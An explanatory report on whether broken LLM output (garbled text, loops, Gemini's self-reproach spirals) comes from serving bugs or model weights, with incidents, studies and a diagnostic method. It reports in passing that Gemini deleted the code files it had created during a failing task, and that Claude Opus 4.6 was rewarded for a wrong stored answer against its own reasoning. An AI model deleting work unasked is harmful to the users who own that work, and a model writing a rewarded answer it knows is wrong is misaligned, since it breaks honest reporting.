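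Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that the company has since added to its API. The API now rejects some requests if a client program has altered the conversation before a block of reasoning. The check is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. It does not apply to clearing on the server, so it would not have caught this bug.

### Complaints about the delay

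Anthropic started investigating in early March. As in 2025, it could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual complaints, and the overlapping problems made the decline look general and inconsistent. It published its explanation seven weeks after the first change and 13 days after fixing the history-clearing bug.

Many customers were angry that Anthropic had first pointed to settings and to changes made in response to feedback. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that some told the company they felt "gaslit". Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but said that "a month to get this out is crummy". His team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's figure of 3% measures something different and covers only the brevity instruction. In LeadDev's *How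 Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre praises the detail of the postmortem but argues that developers need to hear about a problem while it is happening, even before anyone knows the cause.

Others suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut quality to save money. Anthropic told Fortune, Nolan's magazine, that the faults "had specific technical causes that we documented in full in our postmortem". It acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but denied ever making its models worse on purpose. The suspicion was understandable, because the lower effort setting and the clearing of old reasoning were both meant to save time or tokens. But a bug also caused extra cache misses, which use more computing power.

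Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on the day of the postmortem. It promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code, test every system prompt change on each model, and gradually introduce any change that might make the model less capable.

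## Gemini's self-reproach loops of 2025, and breakdowns in correctly served models

Anthropic eventually published the causes of Claude Code's repetition, but the most famous breakdown of 2025 has no such published explanation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* records that between June and early August, users of Google's Gemini posted sessions in which the model repeatedly generated condemnations of itself in the middle of a task.

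The engineer Duncan Haldane shared one of the first cases in June. According to the New York Post's *Google Gemini Glitch Makes chatbot Call Itself a Failure* (2025), Gemini wrote that "the code is cursed, the test is cursed, and I am a fool". Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* reports that Gemini then deleted the code files it had created. In another case, described in Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025), a Reddit user asked Gemini to merge some old files and it called itself "useless" and an "idiot".

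### The compiler session

The best-documented session dates from July, when a Reddit user called Level-Impossible13 left Gemini working unattended on a compiler in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* goes through the log the user found afterwards.

After its first attempt to fix a bug, Gemini wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic". Two attempts later, it called itself "an absolute fool" for missing an error in a macro. After four more, it wrote "the moment of truth" and then "I am defeated". Over more than 20 further attempts, it called itself "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man". In its final report, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and a series of ever larger universes, then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

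The session contains a spiral and a loop, which may have different causes. Gemini was still working during the spiral, but in the loop its text stopped advancing. Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* quotes a passage from the spiral in which Gemini writes that it expects to have a stroke, notes that two operands are in the wrong order, and plans to change only those and run the test again.

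The list of disgraces may explain how Gemini's self-reproach turned into a loop. Each item began with the same words and changed only the ending, and after about a dozen items the endings had reached "everything" and "nothing". No larger ending was left, but the opening words had been repeated so often that another copy was very likely. Research on repetition has found a clear rise in this likelihood after ten copies. If this explanation is right, once the list had begun, it could turn into a loop without any new fault.

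The loop was also fairly short, at roughly 430 tokens (86 copies of about five tokens each). The model may have ended it by producing its stop token, or Cursor or Google's servers may have cut the answer off, but nobody has published which happened.

### What Google disclosed

On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, who led product for Google's AI Studio, replied to a post on X that showed the output. He called it an "annoying infinite looping bug" that Google was working to fix, and added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". A Google DeepMind spokesperson then told Ars Technica, in a statement that Windows Central reprints, that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic. In the month since the July example, Google had shipped updates that addressed the bug.

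Neither of them explained what the bug was or what the updates changed. PC Gamer noted that Kilpatrick had not followed up, and Google does not appear to have published a root cause since.

Google's figure of "less than 1 percent" is only an upper limit, so the actual rate could be one in 150 or one in a million. Google also didn't say whether it was counting requests, sessions or users. The figure could cover every kind of endless loop, and self-reproach may have been a small part of the total.

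Android Authority asked Gemini about the issue, and it answered that it had no feelings and that an infinite looping bug had occurred in certain coding tasks. This answer adds no evidence, because it closely follows what Google had already announced, and Gemini acknowledged the news articles about the issue in the same conversation.

### What "bug" could mean

The most literal reading is a fault in the inference layer. It would fit the small share of traffic and the quick updates, and the GLM-5 case shows that a timing error in the cache can cause repetition. The compiler session is evidence against it, because a damaged cache or sampler would have had to leave Gemini able to follow a program's errors through dozens of attempts. Such a fault should also affect recipes and letters as easily as failed debugging, but the published cases are technical tasks. This second argument is weaker, because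 people post the strangest sessions and a loop in a recipe might not have attracted attention.

A serving fault could still have contributed in a smaller way. If it made Gemini slightly worse at programming, more tests would have failed, and the model would have had more failures to apologise for. An engine that missed a stop token, as happened with Llama 3, would also have kept the model writing after its last apology.

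Decoding settings are another possible cause. Reasoning models loop more at low temperatures, and a company can change a default temperature quickly. But no one has published the temperature used in the compiler session, and it wouldn't explain why the text was about disgrace.

The content of the loops suggests that they came from the model's weights rather than a serving bug. A model is likely to produce fluent self-criticism after a failed test only if it has learned to write that way. A commenter cited by Engadget suggested that Gemini had learned it from programmers who complain online about their own bugs. This may be where the phrases come from, but it can't be the full explanation, because other companies also train their models on internet text and those models did not become known for this behaviour.

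The harness probably contributed as well. By the later attempts, Gemini's context included a long record of failures and its insults to itself. Nobody was there to interrupt, and Cursor apparently let the attempts continue. "Infinite looping" would fairly describe an agent that keeps retrying indefinitely. But if the final report was a single response, Cursor can't have caused the 86 copies directly, because the engine generates a response without going back to the harness.

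Kilpatrick's phrase fits any of these, or several at once. To learn more, researchers need models whose weights they can inspect and change.

### Distress in the open Gemma models

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested whether such output depends on the model. They gave tasks to nine models from seven families, including Google's Gemma, whose weights are public, and rejected every answer. The tasks were number puzzles with no solution, ordinary questions such as the capital of France, and real users' prompts. The rejections were mostly neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), and conversations lasted three to eight turns.

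Each model produced 4,000 responses at temperature 1. Claude Sonnet 4 scored them for frustration from 0 to 10, where 5 or more counts as high and 10 is an incoherent breakdown. GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of the responses, and its scores were within one point of Claude's on 78% of them.

Only Gemma and Gemini models showed much distress. In the eight-turn puzzles, over 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B received a high distress score, compared with less than 1% for every model from another family. Pressure built up over the conversation, and Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. The compiler session had the same structure, with a failing test in place of a dissatisfied user.

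Some of Gemma's worst answers were garbled. One with a score of 10 contained the words "I AM FORGET NEVER. what am trying do doing!" A user who saw only that line might well suspect a broken sampler. ChatGPT produced similarly garbled text in February 2024.

To find the source of the frustration, the researchers compared models from three open families, Gemma, Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, with their base versions. A base version has learned to predict text but hasn't had post-training, the further training that makes it an assistant. Base models don't reliably follow a chat format, so the researchers gave all six models the opening of an answer to continue. They took the openings from frustrated Gemma answers and had Claude reword them to remove Gemma's style. When the opening was still neutral, 2% of the base Gemma's continuations and 6% of the post-trained Gemma's became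 highly frustrated. None of the continuations from the post-trained Qwen and OLMo did. The three base models behaved similarly, so training on human text gave all three families some of this tendency. Post-training then strengthened it in Gemma and weakened it in the other two.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the weights. Soligo and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. They used 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated answer to the same number puzzle.

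| Gemma 3 27B | Responses with high frustration |
| --- | --- |
| Average over all the tests | 35% |
| Three-turn puzzles, with reassuring words in the prompts | 10.5% |
| Average over all the tests, after DPO | 0.3% |
| After DPO, continuing an answer that was already extremely frustrated | 38% |

DPO also made answers to ordinary questions calmer, although the training pairs included no such questions, and scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests did not fall. Training a model to answer puzzles calmly would not fix a serving fault. Training on the calm answers alone, without the frustrated ones for contrast, did not work.

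In the experiment in the last row of the table, the researchers cut off extremely frustrated answers 200 tokens before the end and had several models continue them. No model consistently recovered, including the retrained Gemma. This matters for any theory that combines a serving fault with a tendency in the weights, because a model that almost never starts a spiral may still continue one started by something else, such as a run of corrupted tokens or a history full of insults.

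### From Gemma to Gemini

Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell into self-deprecating spirals in these tests. In one answer it apologised for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". Google had probably shipped its first updates before these conversations took place, because the tested models include GPT-5.2, which came out months after August 2025. If so, the updates had not removed the tendency, though they may have targeted only the endless repetition.

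Google does not release Gemini's weights or its base models, so outsiders can't run the experiments that would identify a cause. They can't repeat the comparison before and after post-training, or retrain Gemini to see whether the behaviour stops. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge this and base the parallel between Gemma and Gemini on similar behaviour. They also lack the details of Gemma's post-training, so even for Gemma they can't identify which step caused the behaviour. Gemini's answers in the tests came through Google's own servers, so the researchers did not control the serving stack.

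Unlike Gemma, both Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro stayed coherent in the tests, however self-critical they became. A learned tendency is the best explanation of the spiral based on this research, but the tests did not reproduce anything like the 86 identical sentences from the compiler session.

### Why reasoning models loop

Exact repetition also occurs in models that researchers run themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave AIME problems to nine open reasoning models. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted an answer as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

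Every model looped at low temperatures, and smaller ones looped more. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for one with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on answers written by the larger QwQ-32B, yet it looped in 30% of its own answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A model that learned perfectly from its teacher would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, with loops on 51% of the hardest and 13% of the easiest.

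They also gave the teacher the text that the student had written just before it got stuck on one problem. The teacher, also using greedy decoding, continued from that text and made progress, so the text alone did not make the loop unavoidable.

Learning errors can cause loops because a useful next step is often hard to identify, while restating a known fact is always easy. To study this, the researchers trained small models on a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a starting point and only one reaches the goal. In the training examples, the traveller takes the correct path with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability p = 0.3. If a model can't tell n paths apart, the best it can do is to divide the 0.7 equally among them:

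probability of each path = (1 − p) / n

With five paths, that is 0.14 each:

| Next step | In the training examples | In a model that can't tell the paths apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct path | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Each of the four wrong paths | 0 | 0.14 |
| Back to the start | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Going back to the start is now the most likely single step, although it was the less common choice in the examples. With greedy decoding, the model goes back every time and never gets out of the loop. A higher temperature lets it try other paths, but the model still hasn't learned which one is right. If it can return from a wrong path and choose again, it needs about seven choices on average to find the correct path, compared with 1.4 for a perfect learner. The student models showed the same pattern on AIME. At high temperatures they rarely looped, but their answers were still much longer than the teacher's.

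A model can also loop by making the same mistake repeatedly. On a problem about divisibility by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error. Each round contained real work, so this loop is closer to Gemini's repeated debugging than to the 86 sentences.

These results apply only partly to Gemini. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and they looped mainly at temperatures below those their developers recommend. The study shows that learning errors can cause loops, but not how often they would in a much larger model with ordinary settings.

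### Loops that survive a change of engine

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 models in conditions closer to ordinary use. They requested long factual lists at a temperature of 0.7, with ordinary top-k and top-p settings. When the smallest model, E2B, listed the 88 constellations, its first 47 entries were mostly correct, but the remaining 41 were all "Volans", with the numbering intact. It looped in seven of eight attempts at this list.

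The loops persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts, changed most of the sampling settings or used a different inference engine. A bug in one engine would not normally affect another. But individual loops did not always recur. Two answers from the largest model looped in vLLM but not when the researchers repeated them in other software. So a bad answer that comes out fine on a second engine does not prove that the first engine was faulty.

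The researchers then edited the weights. In E2B, reversing the sign of a single neuron's output removed the loops on the original prompts, while the largest model needed changes to 1,062 neurons. On prompts and random seeds not used to choose the edits, loops in the four Gemma 4 models fell from 46 of 384 answers to 12. As a control, the researchers also edited randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. The chosen edits clearly did better than the random ones in some of the models, but not in the 26-billion-parameter model, so the result for that model is little evidence of which components cause loops.

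When allowed longer outputs, the two larger models developed a different problem, which the paper calls doom looping. For thousands of tokens, the model keeps returning to a fact it can't recall, correcting itself and rephrasing without settling on an answer. This is the nearest equivalent in an open model to the long middle part of the compiler session, though it doesn't include insults.

The study also shows how a decoding setting can turn good text into nonsense. With a strong repetition penalty of 1.30, the model E4B could no longer write one Rust program correctly. In 22 of 30 attempts, its syntax got worse and worse until it reached the length limit, and it replaced the command `writeln!`, which it had already used, with an invented `writable!`. A standard refusal became "I cannot help with thus". Nothing was wrong with the weights or the engine. A company that tried to suppress loops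 like Gemini's with a strong penalty could cause new complaints about broken code.

### The seahorse emoji

A harmless question can produce a similar spiral. In September 2025, users found that chatbots gave erratic answers when asked whether there was a seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that defines the characters computers can display, does not include one. In one answer recorded by Artificial Analysis, the chatbot offered a tropical fish, a shrimp with a horse and a blowfish, rejected each of them, announced a final answer several times and claimed to consult Poseidon.

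duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* quotes from an analysis of the same name by Theia Vogel, who looked for the mechanism inside a model. Vogel used a method called the logit lens, which takes the numbers in one of the model's middle layers and converts them into token scores as if that layer were the last. According to Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, the late layers combined "seahorse" and "emoji" into a single representation, just as they would for an emoji that exists.

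The last step of the model compares this representation with every token in the vocabulary. Here is a simplified version with three invented features, in which a token gets one point for each feature it shares with the target:

| Candidate | Horse | Sea | Emoji | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seahorse emoji (not in the vocabulary) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Horse emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tropical fish emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
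| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The model can only output one of the lower three. If it outputs the horse, it can detect on the next pass that this is not a seahorse. It then writes a correction and tries again, with the same gap in the vocabulary. In some answers this continues until the model stops making attempts or runs out of tokens.

The model starts from a false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. This casts doubt on Spicker's argument that the model's knowledge of the world is correct, that only its output vocabulary is at fault, and that more factual training would therefore not help. Without the false belief, the model could answer "no" and would never try to produce the missing token. Vogel suggests that the belief may arise because so many people share it, or because so many other sea animals have an emoji. It has a small basis in history. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse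 Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* reports that a Toshiba word processor from 1988 had a seahorse among its built-in pictures.

The case is a useful control because GPT-5 and Claude both failed on the same question. OpenAI and Anthropic run separate serving stacks, and it is very unlikely that both had a fault that only this emoji could trigger.

### An answer that the reasoning rejected

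One behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 looked even more like a sampler fault. During training, the model sometimes worked out one answer and then wrote another, noticed the mistake and made it again. Anthropic called this "answer thrashing" in the model's system card, the report that accompanied its release in February 2026.

In the published example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It correctly derived S = 24 from −½S = −12, but it kept writing 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later wrote in capitals that its fingers were possessed. At the end, it derived 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer.

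The approximate top-k bug of 2025 is an unlikely explanation for this output. A sampler that loses the most likely token replaces it with the next one in the list, and there is no reason for that to be 48 every time. The two cases look similar because here, too, something after the model seems to have replaced its most likely token with another.

The number came from the training data. In this kind of training, the model solves a problem and receives a reward if its answer matches a stored one. The stored answer to this problem was 48, which was wrong, so training rewarded the model for writing 48 and made that answer more likely. The model had also learned to do the arithmetic, which gave 24.

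Anthropic checked this explanation by tracing which internal features had contributed to the written "48". One was a feature that the researchers labelled "say 48", which was already active while the model was processing the question. The researchers also used a tool that describes a model's internal state in words. For one token of the question, its output was that the standard answer was 48. The wrong number was therefore present in the model's computation before the sampler chose any of the output.

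Incorrect stored answers caused many of these episodes, though Anthropic did not attribute all of them to this. It also found that a feature for panic and anxiety was active during them, but the same feature was active in many long stretches of reasoning whose text showed no distress. The company saw no distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to occur often outside training. So if a deployed model calculates one number and prints another, the cause could be a sampler that drops the most likely token rather than a wrong label in the training data.

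## How often the serving stack is to blame

Faulty samplers, late cache writes and wrong answers in the training data can all cause broken text, but no company has published how many of its broken answers come from each. The closest thing to a systematic count is the 2025 study of inference engines by Liu and colleagues.

### 929 bugs in five engines

Liu and colleagues studied bugs in five popular open-source engines: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. On 1 December 2024, these projects had 2,488 closed bug reports on GitHub. The researchers randomly sampled reports from each engine, then removed feature requests, users' own mistakes and reports with too little discussion to analyse, which left 929 bugs.

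Two researchers developed the categories together on half of the bugs and labelled the other half independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.93 for symptoms and 0.87 for root causes, so the labels are fairly reliable.

Of these bugs, 664 appeared while the engine was loading a model or answering requests, and the rest during installation or model conversion. More than half of the 664 crashed the engine. Another 121 gave unexpected output, and in 102 of those the tokens themselves were wrong:

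| Problem with the tokens | Bugs |
| --- | --- |
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Incoherent text | 20 |
| Different output from the same input | 17 |
| Abnormal length | 15 |
| Repetition | 13 |

Of the 664 bugs, 70 (about a tenth) produced garbled, incoherent or repetitive text. A few of the 15 bugs affecting length also belong with these because they produced answers that never stopped.

Mistakes in the engine's own computations contributed to 88 of the 121 cases of unexpected output that Liu and colleagues found. In one, vLLM miscalculated the positions of tokens. Configuration faults contributed to 26 cases, incompatible hardware or software to 15, input and output handling to 13, and memory or cache management to three. These add up to more than 121 because a bug can have several causes. Faults in input and output handling were rare overall, but about a third of them changed the output,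 compared with a twentieth of the incompatibilities, which usually caused a crash.

Only three of the 929 bugs involved faulty synchronisation, the kind of error behind GLM-5's garbled text. Such errors may be that rare, or they may be underreported because they are hard to reproduce. Z.ai needed weeks and simulated traffic to reproduce its own, and someone running vLLM on one machine would seldom see such an error, let alone describe it well enough for a developer to fix it.

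The study can't show how often serving is to blame when a model's output is garbled or loops. It counts bugs, so a fault that garbled one answer has the same weight as one that garbled a million. It doesn't count successful requests, and it leaves out reports where the engine was not at fault, such as loops caused by the model's weights. It also underrepresents vLLM, which supplied 48% of the reports but only 31% of the sample.

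### Later counts

*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 errors in vLLM and SGLang that damaged the output without an error message, and analysed the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked normal but scored worse on benchmarks. One such error lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months looking in the wrong places. Nonsense and loops formed a separate, smaller category. The causes were in the engine's general code (30.6%), its implementations of particular models (25.5%), its kernels (24.5%) and numerical precision (19.4%). Gu and colleagues found these errors by searching for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage", so their search terms partly determined the mix of symptoms.

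*Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library in which the existing tests had missed most of the bugs. About 40% came from code that used a programming interface incorrectly.

In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 705 failures that users reported up to April 2025 on the GitHub pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, rather than those of serving engines. In 239 of these failures, the program ran but behaved incorrectly, including 94 cases of meaningless text and 46 of repetition. The researchers attributed 69 of the 239 to the software and hardware environment, 70 to users' settings or code, 37 to data files and number formats, and 63 to programming errors.

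These categories account for every case, and none of them is a fault in the trained weights. But the list had no category for a tendency that a model learned in training, so a loop of that kind had to be counted under another cause. The result therefore doesn't show that the weights are never to blame. The "unknown" category contains 19 crashes, one hang and no cases of bad output. This is suspicious, because garbled answers usually come without the error message that a crash leaves, so their causes should be harder to find. People are also more likely to file a report when they think a developer can fix the problem.

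A provider's internal records cover all its traffic, but they can miss garbled output. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. About 60% were engine failures, mostly timeouts and exhausted resources, and only about five involved invalid output caused by a wrong configuration. Every incident in the study came with an HTTP error code, which a server sends when a request fails. Nonsense answers normally arrive with a success code, so a list of this kind will miss most of them. Cloudflare's tests of GLM-5.3 also relied on status codes, and missed the fault that leaked other customers' text.

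### Why the published shares can't be averaged

For some incidents, companies have published how much of their service a fault affected. The figures for Claude come from Anthropic, the one for Codex from Tibo and the one for GLM-5 from *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*.

| Incident | Affected share | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude misrouting, from 5 August 2025 | about 0.8% | Sonnet 4 requests |
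| Claude misrouting, 31 August | 16% | Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
| Claude misrouting, in Claude Code | about 30% | users with at least one misrouted message |
| Claude misrouting, on Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at the peak | Sonnet 4 requests |
| Claude misrouting, on Google's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | requests |
| Codex language switching | under 0.25% | sessions |
| GLM-5 cache faults | 0.03% to 0.05% | requests under simulated load |
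| Gemini loops (cause unpublished) | under 1% | "traffic", which Google did not define |

OpenAI (2024) did not report what share of responses was affected on the night ChatGPT produced nonsense. Anthropic did not report this figure for Claude's other two bugs of 2025 or for the three Claude Code changes of 2026.

Five of the eight rows come from a single routing bug, and their values range from under 0.0004% to about 30%. All five can be correct because they measure different things in different places.

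Converting between units, such as sessions and calls, requires facts that the companies have not published. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded 1,589 Codex sessions, which averaged about 136 calls to the model. The language bug affected 0.25% of sessions. If each of those sessions had that many calls and only one went wrong, the bug would have affected about 2 in 100,000 calls. If every call in those sessions went wrong, it would have affected 1 in 400 calls.

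The shares also differ in how badly the output was affected. A misrouted request got a somewhat worse answer, or perhaps a perfectly good one, while Z.ai counted visibly abnormal output. Averaging 16%, 30% and 0.04% would not give a meaningful figure.

### Which causes get published

All but one of the incidents in the table were caused by the serving stack, but this is weak evidence about breakdowns in general, because companies mostly publish an investigation when they have found a bug and fixed it. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 postmortem, "We don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the problems.

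Published cases can overstate how often serving is to blame. Suppose companies investigate 100 breakdowns, 30 caused by serving and 70 by the model's weights. If they publish half of the serving cases and a tenth of the others, serving accounts for 15 of the 22 published cases, or 68%, when its true share is 30%. Published cases could also understate serving's share, because an engineer who reverses a bad update within an hour may never write about it, and a provider can't publish a fault it hasn't noticed.

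Some companies also publish other kinds of findings. OpenAI released its Codex investigation although it had found no single large cause, and Anthropic traced many cases of answer thrashing to its training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which grew from GPT-5.1 onwards, to incentives in training. OpenAI contrasts this slow growth with bugs that cause a test to fail and can be traced to a specific change. A fault with a known start date and a fix is easier to investigate and makes a more satisfying postmortem.

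Research on weights also has a selection problem, because the studies of loops in reasoning models and in Gemma used competition problems and long factual lists, which make models fail unusually often. Their rates therefore don't apply to ordinary requests.

### The two rates that would settle it

Let s be the share of requests that break down because of a serving fault, and m the share that would have broken down even if the serving stack had worked correctly. As long as both are small, the share of all breakdowns that are due to serving is

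s / (s + m)

GLM-5's loops and the forgetfulness in Claude Code both count towards s under this definition, even if GLM-5's own tendency to copy kept its loops going.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, and nobody has published both for any service. The table shows how much the answer depends on them, with illustrative inputs:

| Model-caused breakdowns (m) | Serving share if s is 4 in 10,000 | Serving share if s is 4 in a million |
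| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 29% |

The value used for s, 4 in 10,000, is the middle of the range from Z.ai's stress test, and a quiet service would probably have a much lower rate. No comparable measurement of m exists from ordinary traffic, so the values of m in the table are guesses that span a factor of a thousand.

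The share of breakdowns caused by serving changes from day to day, because the rate of serving faults jumps when someone deploys a faulty update, while the model's own failure rate stays about the same until the model changes. Suppose the model itself garbles 1 in 10,000 responses all year, and serving faults normally garble 1 in a million but garble 1 in 100 during a three-day incident. Serving then causes 1% of breakdowns on an ordinary day and 99% during the incident. Over the whole year, with equal traffic every day, it causes 45%, a figure that isn't close to the share on any single day. A sudden rise in complaints is therefore much better evidence of a serving fault than a low, steady rate of complaints, although a new model can also cause a sudden rise.

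### Long tasks

A fault that is too rare to notice in a chat can be common in an agent's work. If each token has an independent probability p of being hit, the chance of at least one hit in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that strikes one token in 100,000 would affect runs of different lengths as follows. Most of the lengths come from Zhu and colleagues, who recorded 4,265 sessions of developers using Claude Code or Codex for their own work.

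| Run | Output tokens | Chance of at least one hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median call to the model | 214 | 0.2% |
| Average request from the user (about nine calls) | about 4,600 | 4.5% |
| Average session | about 44,000 | 35% |
| A run of 50,000 tokens | 50,000 | 39% |
| 1,107 calls of average length | about 580,000 | 99.7% |

About one session in a hundred had more than 1,100 calls, and these long sessions raise the average. Most sessions are much shorter, so fewer than 35% of sessions would encounter a fault. Sticky routing would lower the share further by concentrating the faults in fewer sessions.

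Not every hit derails the work. If only one in 50 did, about 1% of the 50,000-token runs would fail. People who run agents all day would still see many more failures than people who ask short questions on the same servers.

Longer runs don't by themselves make serving a more likely explanation. If serving faults and model failures both occur at a constant rate per token, the chance that the first breakdown comes from serving is the same after 500 tokens as after 50,000. In practice, neither rate is constant. Model failures probably become more common as a session goes on, because Gemma's output became more frustrated with every rejected answer, and a repeated sentence becomes more likely with each copy. Some serving faults also become more common, since the Claude Code bug appeared only after an idle hour and Cloudflare's leak only with a very long prompt. Nobody has measured which rate grows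 faster.

### Garbled text, loops and spirals

The serving share is likely to differ between symptoms, because serving faults and weights don't produce them in the same proportions. In this invented example, a service has 140 breakdowns per 100,000 requests, of which serving causes 29%:

| Symptom | Caused by serving | Caused by the model | Serving share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garbled or incoherent text | 24 | 3 | 89% |
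| Loop without emotional content | 15 | 87 | 15% |
| Spiral of self-reproach | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Evidence supports the first row's direction. Liu and colleagues found 57 engine bugs with garbled or incoherent text and 13 with repetition, and Yu and colleagues counted 94 meaningless outputs and 46 repetitive ones, so software faults seem to produce nonsense more often than loops. Serving faults caused ChatGPT in 2024, Claude in 2025 and GLM-5 in 2026 to produce garbled or foreign text. A model's weights can also cause nonsense, as Gemma's worst answers show, but Gemma gave those answers only after repeated rejection. If a large hosted model responds to an ordinary question with nonsense, a serving fault is the better first guess.

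Loops are much harder to attribute. An endless row of exclamation marks suggests invalid numbers in the engine, whereas a small reasoning model that keeps restating the same step of a hard problem at low temperature probably does so because of its training. A repeated sentence could come from either source. We can't tell from the published counts which is more likely, because they leave out healthy cases and cases caused by the model.

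The evidence suggests that spirals of self-reproach are more likely to come from a model's weights than from the serving stack. Retraining Gemma almost eliminated them, no company has traced one to a serving fault, and neither of the two bug counts has a category for them. A serving fault may still have caused those in the 2025 Gemini sessions.

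## How to rule out a serving bug

Overall rates can't show what caused a particular breakdown, so an investigator has to test that breakdown directly. No single test rules out every serving fault, because each covers only part of the path from the harness to the screen. The steps below start with the easiest checks and end with one that needs the model's weights.

### Save the evidence before trying again

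A useful record of a bad answer contains:

- the input and output tokens, as numbers as well as text
- the temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties, random seed and any enforced format
- the model version, the host and the version of the harness
- the time, with its time zone, and the request number that the service returned
- the log probabilities of the output tokens, if the service offers them

The token numbers matter because a tokenizer can split the same text in several ways, and special markers may not appear on screen. Most hosted services don't show the input tokens, so their customers should save the complete request instead. With the request number, the provider may be able to find the machine that produced the answer, as OpenAI's engineers did for Codex. The time of the request can link the answer to a known incident, such as the corruption bug in Claude Opus 4.1.

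Log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens, allow an immediate check of the sampler. At temperature 0, every token in the answer should be the one with the highest log probability, apart from exact ties. If any token isn't, the sampler is the most likely cause. If they all are, the kernels could still be faulty, because a wrong sum changes both the reported probabilities and the choice of token. Not every endpoint returns log probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested them from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and 164 (23%) returned them.

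### Read the symptom

A serving fault is more likely when a foreign script appears in the middle of a sentence or a single character repeats to the end of the answer. Fluent text that escalates over many turns makes a fault less likely but doesn't rule it out, since Llama 3's missing stop token led to fluent apologies.

An ordinary loop is weak evidence for or against a serving bug. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* ran five small models locally with the sampler settings their developers recommend. Between 1% and 34% of the answers to prompts for structured output, such as tables and lists, contained a loop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) traces loops in reasoning models to points where the reasoning reaches an impasse, which can happen on a healthy server. The symptom can therefore help an investigator decide what to test first, but the tests are still needed.

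### Check what the harness sent

The next step is to compare the request with what the harness should have sent, including the system prompt, the earlier messages, the tool results, the model's earlier reasoning and the settings. Kimi's test for hosts starts with a similar check.

For an open model, the investigator can also build the prompt independently with the official chat template and compare it, token by token, with the prompt the engine received. This comparison would have revealed the unfinished prompts that vLLM gave to Kimi K2. If the prompts match and their content is correct, the harness and the template did not cause the bad output for that request, but the engine still could have.

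A log on the user's computer may not be enough, because the server can still alter the history after the request arrives, as it did in the Claude Code case.

### Replay the exact input

The investigator should then send the same input to the same endpoint, to another host with the same weights, and to a simple, trusted implementation as a reference. The reference run should use the same weights and input tokens, and process one request at a time without reused caches or speculative decoding, to minimize the possible sources of faults.

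| Same endpoint | Another host | Reference run | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Often fails | Often fails | Often fails | The weights, the settings or the input itself |
| Often fails | Works | Works | The first host's serving stack |
| Often fails | Often fails | Works | A fault that both hosts share, such as an engine bug |
| Works | Works | Works | A rare fault, a fault that has ended, or an unlucky draw by a healthy sampler |

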